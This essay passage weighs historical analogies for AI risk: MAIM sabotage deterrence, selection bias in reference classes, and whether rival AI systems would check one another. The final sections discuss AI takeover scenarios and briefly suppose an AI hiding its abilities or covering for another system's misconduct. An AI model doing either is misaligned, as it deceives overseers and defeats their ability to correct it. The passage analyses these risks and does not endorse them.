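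Nuclear threats can deter even when they are doubtful, whereas MAIM's threat of sabotage has to be almost certain to work. Suppose a government gains *g* if its project succeeds and loses *c* if a rival stops it. It will be deterred only if it thinks the chance of being stopped is greater than *g*/(*g* + *c*). If the loss is a hundred times the gain, as it might be in a nuclear war, a 1% chance is enough. If the loss is only a tenth of the gain, because sabotage destroys some buildings and a year's work, the chance has to be above 91%.

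Critics had made much the same point in words. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) report the objection of Iskander Rehman and his colleagues that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it. They reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. It could steer states away from the most dangerous methods, above all letting AI design its successors without human oversight, and force them to spend money on protection. These benefits are plausible, but smaller than the benefit of preventing the race.

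Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the nuclear parallel is only "pedagogical", because MAIM rests on pre-emption rather than retaliation. They instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That is a better comparison, but such efforts have a mixed record. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 once looked like a clear success, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later used Iraqi sources to argue that it had led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. The computer worm Stuxnet, which Miller lists as a precedent for AI takeover, damaged Iranian centrifuges and slowed Iran's programme but did not end it.

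The reference class should also include states that did nothing. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear facilities but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This case counts against the original argument, which Hendrycks and Khoja summarise as holding that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. Superintelligence might frighten governments more than a Chinese bomb did, but a list of sabotage attempts would omit this case and make sabotage look more likely than it is.

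The MAIM proposal needs more than a credible threat. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, sets out conditions for deterrence to work. Such plans assume that there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* finds much of value in Cold War debates but lists this difficulty among the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

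Governments would also have to know about the threat and believe it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that there may always be somebody who hasn't got the message, and leaves open whether sabotage or an unrestrained race is more likely to end in nuclear escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still work, and their example is the American power grid. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no enemy has taken the grid down. But Hendrycks and Khoja don't show that anyone who could attack the grid wanted to, so the threat may not be why it hasn't happened. Huth and Russett had the same problem with challengers who may never have meant to fight.

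Fearon's work implies that crises are poor evidence of the benefits of a deterrent threat such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If MAIM worked well, cautious governments would never start a forbidden project, and only the most determined would provoke a response. The visible record could then consist mostly of failures. To show its benefits, supporters would need evidence about projects that governments had considered and dropped, which is the evidence governments are least likely to publish.

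### Whether to use analogies at all

Barnett, who had argued with Kokotajlo about disease, later objected to most analogies for AI risk. He complained that people choose them for the picture they create. One researcher compared training an AI to raising a chimpanzee that might one day attack its owner, and Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that the comparison can show that a danger is possible, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely. He also thought it left people with a detailed but false idea of how AI works.

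He allowed analogies for explaining a new idea or describing how someone imagines the future. He also allowed them as members of a reference class, but only if the person using them had looked for all the relevant cases, not just those that evoked the right mood. Otherwise he wanted arguments about AI systems themselves.

Some readers replied that forecasters can't do without comparisons. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* argues that, in general, stories are good for conveying a risk but bad for predicting it, because most are too specific to be probable. Most people who forecast competitively start with historical rates instead. Barnett prefers to extend current trends, but this also assumes that the future will resemble a chosen part of the past.

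Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI, which as far as he knew nobody had done before. Using several classes lets readers see how much the estimate depends on the choice of class, though the author still decides which ones to include. A forecaster can further limit this discretion by listing the classes before looking up the rates, then reporting the whole range and not just the average.

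In 2026 another critic complained that people who worry about AI can dismiss any historical base rate by saying that AI is different. They can say that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around the decades-long delays that past technologies faced in spreading, and that the past warnings that proved false were not about superintelligence. The critic thought this helped explain why people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%, because no evidence about existing systems can count against a future one that nobody has described in detail.

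The complaint is fair when "different" has no definite meaning, but sometimes a difference is plainly relevant. Electricity could not read or write, so the fact that it did not replace all office workers is little evidence about whether AI will. A writer who relies on a difference should say what it is and apply it to every precedent, including those that support the writer's own view. For example, someone who rejects LeCun's comparison with trains because trains cannot make plans should reject Miller's comparison with rabbits for the same reason.

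### A fair sample of the wrong thing

Selection bias and failure to transfer are easy to confuse because both make history misleading. Selection bias means that the cases studied differ systematically from those available to study. Failure to transfer means that even a complete and accurate record describes something that behaves differently from AI. More historical research can correct selection bias but may not fix failure to transfer.

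Suppose that coalitions stop 90% of would-be conquerors in famous wars, 50% in all known systems of states, and 20% of future AI systems that try to take over. Someone who estimates the AI figure from the famous wars is wrong by 70 percentage points. Using a complete survey of states cuts the error to 30 points. If the true figure for AI were 85%, the famous wars would give a better estimate than the complete survey, but only by luck.

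The main problem with LeCun's list is selection bias, and a proper count of warnings would improve it a great deal. The larger problem with MAIM is whether its precedent applies to AI, since even perfect knowledge of nuclear deterrence would not show whether threats to sabotage AI projects deter states. Kokotajlo's examples of conquest have both problems.

One way to judge whether a historical pattern will apply to AI is to check whether it held when the setting changed in the past. Levy and Thompson found that great powers balanced against the strongest armies in Europe but not against the strongest navies. If the pattern did not carry over from land to sea, among the same governments in the same centuries, researchers should not assume that it will carry over to AI.

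### Will AI systems keep one another in check?

The hope that many AI systems will restrain one another also draws on history. The science-fiction writer David Brin argued in *Wired* in 2023 that societies have restrained powerful people most successfully by dividing power among rivals who watch one another, and that we should set AI systems against each other in the same way. LeCun has likewise suggested that well-designed AI systems would stop badly designed ones. Neither argument depends on the claim that rivals have *always* stopped would-be dominators, which is closer to what Waltz wrote about states. Indeed, Brin thinks that small elites ruled most societies in recorded history.

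Any test of the claim that threatened states always balance has to include systems that ended in conquest, not just Europe, which nobody conquered. In the wider survey by Kaufman and his colleagues, domination was about as common as balance. Schroeder and his critics agreed that many threatened states did not balance, so the claim is wrong on any of these accounts.

Whether the pattern carries over depends on why states balance when they do. Waltz explains balancing by assuming that governments want to survive. An AI system may have no such wish, or may care about a task that a more powerful system offers to help with. States also need time to balance. Qin took only nine years to conquer its last six rivals, who had known for more than a century that it was dangerous. An AI that improved quickly, or hid its abilities, might leave its rivals much less time.

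The contrast between armies and navies is discouraging here, because a leading AI system would probably resemble a sea power with trade to offer more than it would resemble Napoleon's army. Companies and governments would want access to it, and many would gain more by using it than by opposing it.

The number of AI systems may also be misleading, because a million copies of one model are not independent rivals, and different models may share training data, methods and faults. The formula used earlier for historians who copy one another gives a rough estimate of the effect. A hundred systems whose behaviour had a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

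Finally, a balance of power among the strong does not necessarily protect anyone else. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland, partly so that none of them would gain too much more than the others. They preserved the balance, but Poland disappeared from the map for more than a century. The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés destroy the Aztec empire that threatened them, then came under Spanish rule. People who rely on AI systems to restrain one another are assuming that they will be treated better than the Poles or the Tlaxcalans were.

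Some of these doubts concern present facts, which researchers can investigate without historical evidence. They can test whether one AI system reports another's misconduct or helps to hide it, and whether systems from different companies make the same mistakes. This would follow Goldthorpe's advice that sociologists test their theories in the present when they can.

History therefore supports at most a conditional version of the argument. When several powers are of roughly similar strength, value their own independence and can see a threat coming, they often resist whoever threatens to dominate them, and sometimes succeed. If AI systems meet those conditions, rivalry among them could make a takeover harder. Anyone relying on this argument would still have to show that the systems are independent, would act in time, and would have some reason to protect people as well as themselves.
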